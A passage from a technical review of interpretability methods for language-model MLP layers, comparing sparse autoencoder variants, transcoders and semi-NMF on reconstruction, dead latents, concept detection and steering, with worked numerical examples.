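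A gate that is either open or closed provides no gradient for training. The researchers therefore added a second task, in which the gate values alone have to reconstruct x. Each training step takes about 50% more compute as a result, but the gated autoencoders showed no shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

JumpReLU autoencoders achieve the same goal with a threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) observe that the encoder's raw value for an absent feature is low but not always negative. Suppose the raw value is 2 when the feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A plain ReLU keeps the false 0.3. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the correct value of 2 to 1.7. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold θ to zero and leaves higher values unchanged, so with θ = 0.5 the values become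 2 and 0.

Each latent learns its own threshold. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so it doesn't depend on how strongly they activate. Moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change the loss on any one token, so the ordinary slope would again be zero. The researchers instead estimate the slope of the average loss from tokens whose raw values lie very close to the threshold. If activating the latent on those tokens reduces reconstruction error by less than λ, the threshold goes up.

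TopK autoencoders keep the k largest latent activations on each token and set the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity in advance, so they don't need a sparsity penalty, but it also gives a full stop as many latents as a difficult technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

| Method | Which latents are active | What it repairs | Main drawback |
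|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Those with a positive value | – | Shrinkage |
| Gated | Those with a positive gate | Shrinkage | More computation in training |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | Shrinkage and weak false readings | More settings to tune |
| TopK | The k largest on each token | Shrinkage and the need to tune λ | The same k for every token |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch, k per token on average | The fixed k of TopK | Needs a threshold once training is over |

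The JumpReLU paper compared three of these methods on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations consistently better than gated ones and at least as well as TopK ones, including on the MLP output. Five people rated 405 latents without knowing which method had produced them, and found the three methods' latents about equally easy to interpret. Among the large public collections, Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU autoencoders and Llama Scope uses TopK ones.

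Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction does not reliably make autoencoders more useful for other tasks. The plain L1 version removes weak features, which is a good reason to avoid it when looking for features associated with correct answers, but there is little evidence for preferring one of the newer methods over another.

### What the reading site changes

When a sparse autoencoder is trained on MLP hidden activations, each decoder direction has one entry per neuron, so each latent represents a group of neurons that tend to be active together in fixed proportions. Multiplying the direction by the output matrix gives what the group adds to the residual stream. In the toy layer from earlier, with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1), a latent with decoder direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) adds 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, −1) = (1.4, −0.6).

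This site has two disadvantages. The reconstruction loss counts errors equally in all directions, including the many that the output matrix sends to zero, so the autoencoder can use latents to represent patterns that have no effect outside the layer. The autoencoder is also large. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would have about 3.3 billion weights with eight latents per neuron, compared with 270 million for an autoencoder on the MLP output with eight latents per entry.

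When a sparse autoencoder is trained on the MLP output, each decoder direction is a direction the layer writes to the residual stream, and any reconstruction error is an error in what later layers receive. But the latents don't show which neurons were active or what in the layer's input led it to write a given direction.

A transcoder fills this gap by predicting the layer's output from its input. With h as the input,

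f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)
ŷ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises ‖MLP(h) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, each latent then has two vectors: an encoder vector in the space of the layer's input and a decoder vector in the space of its output. The encoder vector tells us which property of the input activates the latent, and the decoder vector tells us what the latent adds to the residual stream.

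Barez and colleagues recommend transcoders for MLP layers for this reason. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer for the Qwen-3 models.

However, a transcoder is a substitute for the layer. It learns to produce similar outputs, but may compute them differently from the neurons. There is also some doubt about how much it adds to looking at neurons, since many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", according to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026).

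### Two early studies of MLP layers

In 2023 two groups showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in language models, but they had very different experiences with MLP layers.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion vectors of hidden activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Of the tokens on which its activation was above 5, 98% were Arabic script.

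No single neuron did this. The latent's decoder direction had sizeable entries for 27 neurons, and the neuron that most closely matched the latent's activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent from the activations made the model less likely to predict Arabic text. This effect matters because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on how the model used them.

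The typical latent was also easier to understand than the typical neuron. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to judge which tokens the latent would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

To check whether the features reflect what the model has learned or only patterns in the text, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder. Many of its latents each responded to one particular token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. So the trained model contributes structure of its own.

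In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small multi-layer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In these streams, the autoencoder latents were easier to interpret than the features found by other methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

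Their attempt on MLP layers had mixed success. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never activated on any text. In an autoencoder with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, except in early layers. With so few usable latents, the autoencoder could not represent more features than the layer had neurons, which was the reason for using it.

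The autoencoder's design probably contributed to latents becoming inactive in MLP layers. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, and more latents stayed active in these layers when they used separate matrices. They also trained on only 5 to 50 million activation vectors and did not revive inactive latents, whereas Bricken and colleagues did revive them.

### Dead latents

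A latent that never activates is called dead. It receives no training signal, so without intervention it tends to stay dead. Barez and colleagues put the share of dead latents in poorly tuned autoencoders at 10 to 50%.

At four points during training, Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents, meaning those that had not activated for 12,500 steps. They gave each one the direction of an activation vector that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly, and made the new encoder vector short so that the latent would respond only weakly at first. This produced more interpretable latents and a lower loss, but the loss jumped at each restart.

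A smoother method is to add a term to the loss, called AuxK, that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. TopK autoencoders usually include this term. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that it eliminated almost all dead latents by the end of training. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used it on vectors from a system for searching medical texts, and the average number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216.

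Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced a large part of the problem to the average activation vector, μ. Before training, the encoder's raw value for latent i is

w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

where w_i is the latent's encoder vector. The first part is the same for every token. Suppose one entry of x is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. If w_i has −0.01 at that entry, the constant part is −10, and nothing in the text can make the latent active. With +0.01 the latent is active on everything.

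They measured the problem with the ratio r between the size of the average vector and the size of the variation around it. For ReLU autoencoders, they derived that the share of latents dead at the start is Φ(−4.26/r). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 4.26 applies to a sample of 100,000 activations. Almost no latents are dead when r is 1, and about a third are when r is 10. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, r had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual share of dead latents.

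Subtracting the average vector before training removed this cause of dead features in every model tested. AuxK was much less effective when r was high. The bias b_d can in theory learn the average, but this takes a very long time. Bricken and colleagues initialised b_d near the centre of the data, which may partly explain why their autoencoders did better on an MLP layer.

Dead latents now seem avoidable in language models. Simon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with no dead latents for every language model they tried, although they used only one middle layer per model. Very sparse autoencoders may still develop dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data, they became more common in BatchTopK autoencoders with only 15 active latents per input, even with the extra loss term.

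A latent can also be useless for a particular study without being dead. The JumpReLU paper counts a latent as dead only if it is active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. A latent that is active on one in 100,000 web tokens is well above that threshold, but it may never be active at the last token of any of 1,000 exam questions. If so, it can't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Measuring quality

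Three measures are common. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and lower means sparser. Explained variance says how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations:

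loss recovered = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_normal)

Here L_normal is the model's usual prediction loss, L_removed is its loss when researchers set the activations to zero, and L_rebuilt is its loss when they replace the activations with the reconstruction. If these losses are 3, 4 and 3.21, the autoencoder recovers 79% of the loss. The 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied also recovered 79%, and their largest autoencoder recovered 94.5%.

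A high percentage can be misleading because it depends on how much the loss rises when the activations are set to zero. If zeroing them raises the loss from 3 to 12, as might happen in the residual stream, a reconstruction that raises it to 3.5 scores 94%, even though an increase of 0.5 is large. Cunningham and colleagues found that rebuilding one layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of 0.47. Many papers therefore also report the difference in loss, L_rebuilt − L_normal.

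*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists eight measures of reconstruction quality. They are useful for comparing autoencoders at the same L0, since allowing more active latents almost always improves the reconstruction. But none of them shows whether the L0 is wrong for the data, or whether training with another random seed would produce different latents.

All these measures are usually averaged over general text, which can hide failures on exam questions. A more direct test is to replace the model's activations with their reconstructions while it answers the exam questions. If the model normally gets 700 of 1,000 questions right but only 620 with the reconstructions, the autoencoder has lost information that the model needed.

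### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every activation vector is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, x = x̂ + r, where r now stands for the error vector. Suppose x is an MLP output and w is the unembedding row for the correct option minus the row for a wrong one. Leaving aside layer normalisation, the layer's direct contribution to the difference between the two logits is

w · x = w · x̂ + w · r

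Training keeps r short but doesn't use w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an average direction accounts for 0.02% of the variance. An autoencoder that explains 95% of the variance could miss about 200 such directions completely, possibly including the one that determines the answer.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves with a two-dimensional example that the usual scores cannot rule this out. Suppose the activations on two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One autoencoder rebuilds them as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and another as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Both use one latent per token and have the same squared error, but they preserve different coordinates. Which is better depends on the coordinate that the model uses for its answer. In practice, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK autoencoders disturbed the language model's predictions less than other autoencoders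 with the same L0 and squared error.

An autoencoder could leave features that matter for an answer in its reconstruction error for several reasons. The features may be weak, so that an L1 penalty shrinks them to zero or other latents fill all k places in a TopK autoencoder. They may also be too rare in the training text, because the number of latents is limited and a latent for a common pattern lowers the average loss more than one for a fact that comes up once in a billion tokens. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they added latents, which suggests that even their largest autoencoder had missed some. Finally, a feature may not be a single direction. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses circles to represent numbers.

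The errors also add up when researchers replace many layers at once. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the output of their own MLP layer and every later one. When these transcoders replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half the prompts.

To test whether the error contains anything relevant, one can train a probe on r alone to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the probe does much better than chance, a search restricted to latents may miss part of the signal. Experiments that change a latent should also keep the error in the activation. Bricken and colleagues removed a latent by subtracting f_i d_i from the original x instead of passing on an edited x̂, so that any change in the output came from that latent and not from reconstruction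 error.

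## How non-negative matrix factorisation does the same job

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) also describes each activation vector as a sum of shared features with varying strengths. It calculates the features and their strengths together from one table of activations, without training an encoder to estimate the strengths.

Let A be the table, with one row per neuron and one column per token. NMF looks for two smaller matrices, Z and Y, such that

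A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature and has one entry per neuron. Each column of Y belongs to one token and holds its coefficients, one for each of the k features. The researcher chooses k. For a single token with activation vector a, the equation becomes

a ≈ y_1 z_1 + y_2 z_2 + … + y_k z_k

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder computes the same sum plus a constant, b_d. In ordinary NMF, no entry of A, Z or Y may be negative.

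### Why a ban on subtraction tends to produce parts

*Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and Seung, 2000) analysed two simple procedures for computing Z and Y. In 1999, Lee and Seung had applied the method to 2,429 photographs of faces, each with 361 pixels. They set the number of features to 49, and most looked like parts of faces, such as mouths and noses in different positions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative numbers in both matrices, produced features that looked more like distorted whole faces.

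For example, PCA can use a feature that contains both glasses and a moustache to reconstruct a face with only glasses, because another feature can subtract the moustache. NMF can't subtract features, so using this one would leave an error in the picture. The error is lowest when each feature contains only things that nearly always occur together, so the features tend to be small pieces that many faces share.

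The two researchers also applied NMF to word counts from encyclopedia articles. The word "lead" was prominent in two features, one with "metal" and "copper" and the other with "person" and "rules". A polysemantic neuron poses the same problem, since its row of the table belongs to several features.

Lee and Seung (1999) did not expect NMF to find parts in all data, and thought it would probably fail on photographs of objects taken from very different angles. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) point out in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* that later experiments often produced features that were not sparse, and that NMF does not always recover the parts of a whole.

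### Negative activations

Gated neurons often have negative activations, which ordinary NMF can't represent.

One way to remove the negative values is to split each neuron into two rows, one for its positive values and one for the size of its negative values. Two neurons with activations (3, −2) become four rows with values (3, 0, 0, 2), which keeps all the information. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table would have 28,672 rows instead of 14,336.

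However, splitting fits badly with the idea that features add. Suppose one feature raises a neuron's activation by 3 and another lowers it by 2. When both are active, the activation is 1, which becomes (1, 0) in the split table. But the split features, (3, 0) and (0, 2), add up to (3, 2), so NMF may need a third feature to represent the combination.

Ding and colleagues proposed semi-NMF, which requires only Y to be non-negative. The two features then correctly add up to 3 − 2 = 1. For gated models, semi-NMF therefore fits the superposition hypothesis better than splitting does.

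Ding and colleagues derived semi-NMF from k-means clustering, which sorts data points into k groups and describes each point by the average of its group. K-means is already a factorisation in which the columns of Z are the group averages and each column of Y has a 1 for the point's group and zeros elsewhere. Semi-NMF lets a point belong to several groups, with any non-negative strength in each.

They also tested adding a constant to every entry in the table, a cruder remedy for negative values. On one data set with two classes, the share of points that semi-NMF grouped correctly fell from 59% to 50%, no better than guessing.

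The original argument that NMF finds parts applies only partly to semi-NMF, because semi-NMF features can have negative entries. One feature can therefore cancel another on a particular neuron, much as in PCA. In a small example with two features, Ding and colleagues got an error of 0.27944 with semi-NMF and 0.27940 with the best factorisation without sign restrictions. They count this close fit as an advantage, but it also suggests that banning negative coefficients restricts the factorisation very little.

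Researchers have used both versions to study neural networks. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Some of the factors related to how the network selects moves, though the researchers called these findings preliminary. Barez and colleagues report that Yun and colleagues used a method like semi-NMF the same year on the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer.

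### The semi-NMF algorithm

It is hard to find the best Z and Y at once, but easy to improve one while holding the other fixed, so the algorithm alternates between them. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, describe a version for MLP hidden activations:

1. Fill Z with random numbers of either sign, and Y with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Hold Y fixed and calculate the features by least squares: Z ← A Yᵀ (Y Yᵀ + λI)⁻¹.
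3. In each column of Z, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Rescale each row of Y to length 1, and rescale the matching column of Z so that the product ZY stays the same.
5. Hold Z fixed and update the coefficients with the formula below.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the error has barely fallen for 500 rounds, or for at most 20,000 rounds.

In step 2, I is the identity matrix and λ is a very small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula for step 5 is

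Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋ Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊ Y) )

Here [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M and sets the others to zero, while [M]₋ contains the absolute values of the negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. The division and the square root apply to each entry.

The slope of the squared error with respect to a coefficient is 2 × (denominator − numerator). The formula raises the coefficient when the numerator is larger and lowers it when the denominator is larger, so it moves the coefficient in the direction that reduces the error. The numerator and denominator can't be negative, so the coefficient can't become negative. A coefficient of zero would stay at zero, so Y has to start with positive numbers.

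For example, with a single feature z = (1, 2) and a token a = (3, 1), z · a and z · z are both 5, so the best coefficient is 1. Starting from 0.25, the formula multiplies the coefficient by √(5/1.25) = 2 and gives 0.5. The next two rounds give 0.71 and 0.84. If the token were (−3, −1) instead, the numerator would be zero and the coefficient would drop to zero in the first round.

If two features point in similar directions, a high coefficient for one increases the term [ZᵀZ]₊ Y in the denominator for the other, which lowers the other's coefficient. This keeps the factorisation from counting the same activity twice.

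Ding and colleagues proved that their coefficient update never increases the error, and that the least-squares step (without λ) finds the best features for the current coefficients. The algorithm may still end in a local minimum, where small changes no longer help but a very different factorisation would have a lower error. The proof doesn't cover step 3, which can increase the error.

The algorithm can start from k-means clusters instead of random numbers. Shafran and colleagues found that it needed 1,484 rounds on average with this start, compared with 3,325 with a random one. The features scored about equally well either way.

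### Sparse features or sparse coefficients

Step 3 makes the features sparse. In Llama-3.1-8B, each feature keeps 144 of the 14,336 neurons, so one can list the neurons that define it.

The superposition hypothesis assumes a different kind of sparsity, in which few features are active on each token, so each column of Y would have few non-zero entries. Semi-NMF doesn't produce this automatically. When Ding and colleagues factorised seven data sets without a sparsity constraint, between 82% and 99.9% of the coefficients were above zero. They used at most 20 features, and using more might give sparser coefficients.

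Researchers can also enforce sparsity on Y directly. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons, adds an L1 penalty on the coefficients, like the one in the original sparse autoencoders.

Suslik and colleagues use a different rule when they factorise a model's token embeddings. For each feature, they keep the largest 1% of coefficients across tokens and set the rest to zero. With 200 features, tokens have two active features on average, but some may have many and others none. The coefficients can also be negative, so this is no longer a form of semi-NMF.

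The choice between sparse features and sparse coefficients depends partly on where the activations are read. Individual entries are natural units only in the hidden activations, so sparse features make most sense there. Sparse coefficients make more sense in the MLP output and the residual stream.

### From a group of neurons to a residual-stream direction

A feature in the hidden activations is a weighted group of neurons, like a latent of a sparse autoencoder trained at that site. The output matrix again turns it into the direction that the group adds to the residual stream:

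f_i = W_V z_i

The product of f_i with the unembedding matrix then gives the feature's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues also calculate the input direction in the residual stream that most strongly activates the group, by adding up the input vectors of its neurons with the same weights. This is only approximate in gated models, where each neuron has two input vectors.

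The matrix Y can also be used to interpret features, because row i contains feature i's coefficient on every token in the data. Suslik and colleagues factorised activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on sentences about Harry Potter and on unrelated sentences. The tokens with the largest coefficients included "Sorting", "Chamber" and "owls" for one feature, and were all the word "that" for another.

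### An example with four tokens

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and we record their activations at the last token before each of four answers. Two answers are correct, with activations (0, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2). The other two are incorrect, with activations (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2).

No single neuron separates the two groups. Neuron 1 has the values 0 and 2 for correct answers and 2 and 4 for incorrect ones, so a value of 2 could mean either. Neurons 2 and 3 each have the values 1 and 2 in both groups.

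The features (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) reproduce all four tokens exactly. For example, (2, 2, 2) is the sum of all three, and (4, 2, 2) is twice the first plus twice the third. The table gives the coefficients for these features and for two other sets that also fit exactly.

| Token | Answer | Features (1,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | One feature per neuron | Features (0,1,1), (2,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
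| (0, 1, 1) | Correct | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | Correct | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| (2, 1, 1) | Incorrect | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (4, 2, 2) | Incorrect | 2, 0, 2 | 4, 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Non-zero coefficients | | 8 | 11 | 5 |

In the first set, the coefficient of (0, 1, 1) is 1 for both correct answers and 0 for both incorrect ones. It equals (a_2 + a_3 − a_1)/2, so a linear probe with access to the labels could find the same rule from the raw neurons. The factorisation finds the feature without labels, so researchers need them only to choose among a few features rather than among all possible directions.

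Treating each neuron as its own feature also gives an error of zero, although none of the resulting features separates the groups. We therefore can't use the error to choose between the two sets of features. If we choose by sparsity instead, we pick the first set, because it has 8 non-zero coefficients and the single neurons have 11.

But the sparsest set in the table has only two features. It replaces (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) with their sum, (2, 1, 1), because the two have equal coefficients on all four tokens. If the two features represent separate properties that happen to coincide in this small sample, the sparsest factorisation is wrong to merge them. We could detect the mistake only with data in which the properties occur separately.

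A feature's coefficient also depends on which other features are available. If we combine (0, 1, 1) with (1, 0, 0), the fit is again exact, but the coefficients of (0, 1, 1) become 1 and 2 for the correct answers and the same for the incorrect ones, so the feature no longer separates the groups.

### Many factorisations fit equally well

Some differences between factorisations don't matter. The features can come in any order, and doubling a feature while halving its coefficients changes nothing. Other differences change what the features mean. For any two features,

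y_1 z_1 + y_2 z_2 = (y_1 + y_2) z_1 + y_2 (z_2 − z_1)

The right-hand side describes the same activations with the features z_1 and z_2 − z_1. Its coefficients are still non-negative, and semi-NMF allows features to have negative entries, so this factorisation is always valid. Semi-NMF with two or more features therefore has no unique solution unless researchers add another requirement.

Sparsity can be that requirement. The new feature z_2 − z_1 usually involves the neurons of both original features, and the new coefficient y_1 + y_2 is above zero wherever either original coefficient is. Favouring sparse features or sparse coefficients therefore tends to count against such mixtures. Ordinary NMF is stricter even without sparsity, because it allows this mixture only if z_2 − z_1 has no negative entries.

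Barez and colleagues note that ordinary NMF has a unique solution under certain assumptions, for example that each feature occurs almost alone in at least one data point. In the four-token example, (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1) are the only pair of features that meets this condition. This condition probably fails for language models, because a token's activations reflect the word, its position and the surrounding topic at once.

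Even without a guarantee, different algorithms might agree in practice. Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026), in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, compared NMF algorithms in more than 400 experimental settings on synthetic data, text, images and audio. When the errors were similar, the algorithms reached clearly different solutions in only four settings.

Lu and colleagues count two solutions as equivalent if one is a rotation of the other, which makes this result less reassuring for interpretability. For any rotation matrix R, (ZR)(RᵀY) = ZY, so the fit is identical. But the columns of ZR are different groups of neurons from the columns of Z and would need different interpretations. The experiments use ordinary NMF, which allows fewer rotations because most would produce negative entries.

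### Scoring a new token

The matrix Y contains coefficients only for the tokens in A. To find the coefficients of a new token with activation vector a, one keeps Z fixed and looks for the non-negative y that minimises

‖a − Zy‖²

Repeating step 5 alone calculates the coefficients for a fixed Z. With Z fixed, every local minimum is also a global one, so the starting values matter much less than when fitting both matrices. A fair test of whether a feature predicts correct answers needs this step, because it requires fitting Z on one set of questions and calculating the coefficients on another.

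A simpler score is the dot product of the feature with the activations, but this ignores the other features. For (0, 1, 1) in the four-token example, the dot products are 2 and 4 for the correct answers and also 2 and 4 for the incorrect ones, so the feature would look useless.

Shafran and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. They score a sentence by the highest value among its tokens. In the example, the correct answers score 1 and 0.82 and both incorrect ones score 0.58, so the score separates the two groups.

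However, cosine similarity doesn't correct for overlap between features. The token (10, 11, 1) contains (0, 1, 1) once and (1, 1, 0) ten times. Its cosine similarity with (0, 1, 1) is 0.57, slightly lower than for the two incorrect answers, which do not contain the feature. Researchers who select features by their coefficients and then score new questions by cosine similarity may therefore get inconsistent results.

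### Differences from a sparse autoencoder

Semi-NMF can work with far less data than sparse autoencoders, which can take billions of activation vectors to train. Shafran and colleagues factorised activations from 200 sentences, and Suslik and colleagues used 600 sentences for each concept. Avrahamy and colleagues list the need for large-scale activation data as a drawback of sparse autoencoders.

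Shafran and colleagues trained small autoencoders, with 100 latents each, on the same sentences as their factorisation. A weak sparsity penalty left too many latents active and a strong one produced many dead latents, so they trained 252 autoencoders to find usable ones. For 1,000 exam questions with one token each, semi-NMF is therefore a realistic option, but training a new autoencoder probably isn't. With so few questions, some of 100 semi-NMF features may still reflect the peculiarities of a handful of questions.

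Semi-NMF also uses far fewer features. Shafran and colleagues mostly used 100 to 400, while autoencoders can have millions of latents, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and semi-NMF with 400 features for 14,336 neurons can't recover that many. It finds the groups of neurons that best account for one set of texts. This may suit a study of exam questions, but the features may not carry over to other text.

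Memory is one reason for the small numbers of features. An autoencoder processes one batch of tokens at a time and discards their latent activations. The usual semi-NMF algorithm keeps the coefficients of all tokens until it finishes, so *DUNE* had to limit its semi-NMF baseline to 400,000 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight features per neuron and 400,000 tokens would mean about 46 billion coefficients, or 184 gigabytes at four bytes each. With 100 features, the same tokens need only 40 million coefficients.

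Semi-NMF has no trained encoder, so it must solve a small optimisation problem for each new token. An autoencoder is faster, but Barez and colleagues report that its encoder may produce a less sparse description than a full search would find. Speed hardly matters for 1,000 exam questions and 100 features, but it would matter for checking every token in a model's input and output.

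## How the two methods compare, and how much their features depend on the method

Sparse autoencoders and semi-NMF can describe the same activations with different features, so the choice of method may determine which features appear to be associated with correct answers. Shafran and colleagues compared the two methods in language models by testing whether a feature responds to the concept it seems to stand for, and whether steering with the feature makes the model write about that concept.

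### Detecting a concept

The researchers factorised MLP hidden activations from several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small into 100, 200, 300 or 400 features. Their 200 sentences illustrated 20 concepts taken at random from Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions of autoencoder latents. For each feature, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, what the tokens with the highest coefficients had in common. They then generated five new sentences that fitted its description and five neutral ones.

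If s_concept and s_neutral are the two groups' average cosine similarities with the feature, taking the highest value in each sentence, the concept-detection score is

log(s_concept / s_neutral)

It is above zero when the feature responds more to its own concept. With natural logarithms, 0.69 means the similarity is twice as high.

More than 75% of the semi-NMF features scored above zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average score ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first, where attention has not yet mixed in much context. The researchers also sampled latents from the Llama Scope and Gemma Scope autoencoders for the MLP output, and these did about as well or slightly worse. The small autoencoders they trained on the same 200 sentences did worse.

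The public latents were at some disadvantage. Their descriptions came from Neuronpedia, while the descriptions of the semi-NMF features were newly written from clean example sentences. Scoring everything by cosine similarity also ignores an autoencoder's encoder, which determines whether a latent is active.

### Steering towards a concept

For the second test, the model continued the words "I think that" while the researchers added a feature to its activations. They used seven strengths, each with both signs, since a feature may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. Eight continuations per setting gave 112 texts per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated the texts from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well they expressed the concept. A feature's final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best setting.

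This test had an additional baseline, difference-in-means. For each concept, the researchers averaged the activations over 72 sentences that expressed it and subtracted the average over 72 neutral sentences. The method is supervised because someone has to name the concept first.

With 100 features per layer, semi-NMF steered better than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means. The effects were modest, though. The average score in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.10 in the first layer, where steering quickly made the text incoherent, and 0.45 in the best of the five layers.

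Three things limit what we can conclude from this. First, the researchers sampled 100 latents at random from each public autoencoder, so they measured how well a typical latent steers, not how well the best latent for a concept does. The public autoencoders were also trained on general text and at a different site in the model. Second, semi-NMF never had more than 500 features, and its advantage may not hold with thousands. Third, a language model judged the results, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, but on only 50 examples.

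The advantage over difference-in-means should also be interpreted cautiously, because that baseline was used to reproduce descriptions that GPT-4o-mini had written for features from the other methods. If a description was vague or slightly wrong, the 72 sentences based on it would have been too.

### Neurons for weekdays

The same paper has a more precise experiment on how groups of neurons combine. In a factorisation of sentences about time, the features for the seven days of the week shared many of their strongest neurons, but each feature also had some neurons that the others lacked. The researchers amplified either the shared neurons or one day's exclusive neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured how the logits of the seven day names changed.

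| Amplified neurons | Change for the day itself | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 | – |

The shared neurons raise the logits of all the days by a similar amount, and the exclusive neurons favour a particular day. Tuesday's exclusive neurons hardly raise Tuesday's own logit, but they lower the other days' logits by 2.7 on average. This still makes Tuesday more likely, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

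The distinction matters for exam questions. Suppose the options are four weekdays. The answer margin is the logit of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. Amplifying the shared neurons would raise all four logits by about 5 but could change the margin by at most 1.3. A feature can therefore have a sensible description and a large effect on the logits without doing much to make the answer right.

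Shafran and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern when they factorised the features themselves to get broader "parent" features. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of the tokens that a parent's component features promoted most were also among the 50 tokens the parent promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen features.

### How much selection matters

Wu and colleagues (2025) had already concluded from their steering benchmark, AxBench, that even simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed in *Steering LLMs?* that this result depends heavily on how one selects and labels the latents.

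They worked with Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model, and Gemma Scope autoencoders for two layers of its residual stream. Instead of asking a language model to describe each latent, they used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A latent predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each pair of latent and tag with a modified F1:

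2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), where c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 5% of posts, c is about 53, so one false positive counts as much as 53 false negatives. This weighting favours latents that are rarely active on other topics, even if they miss many relevant posts.

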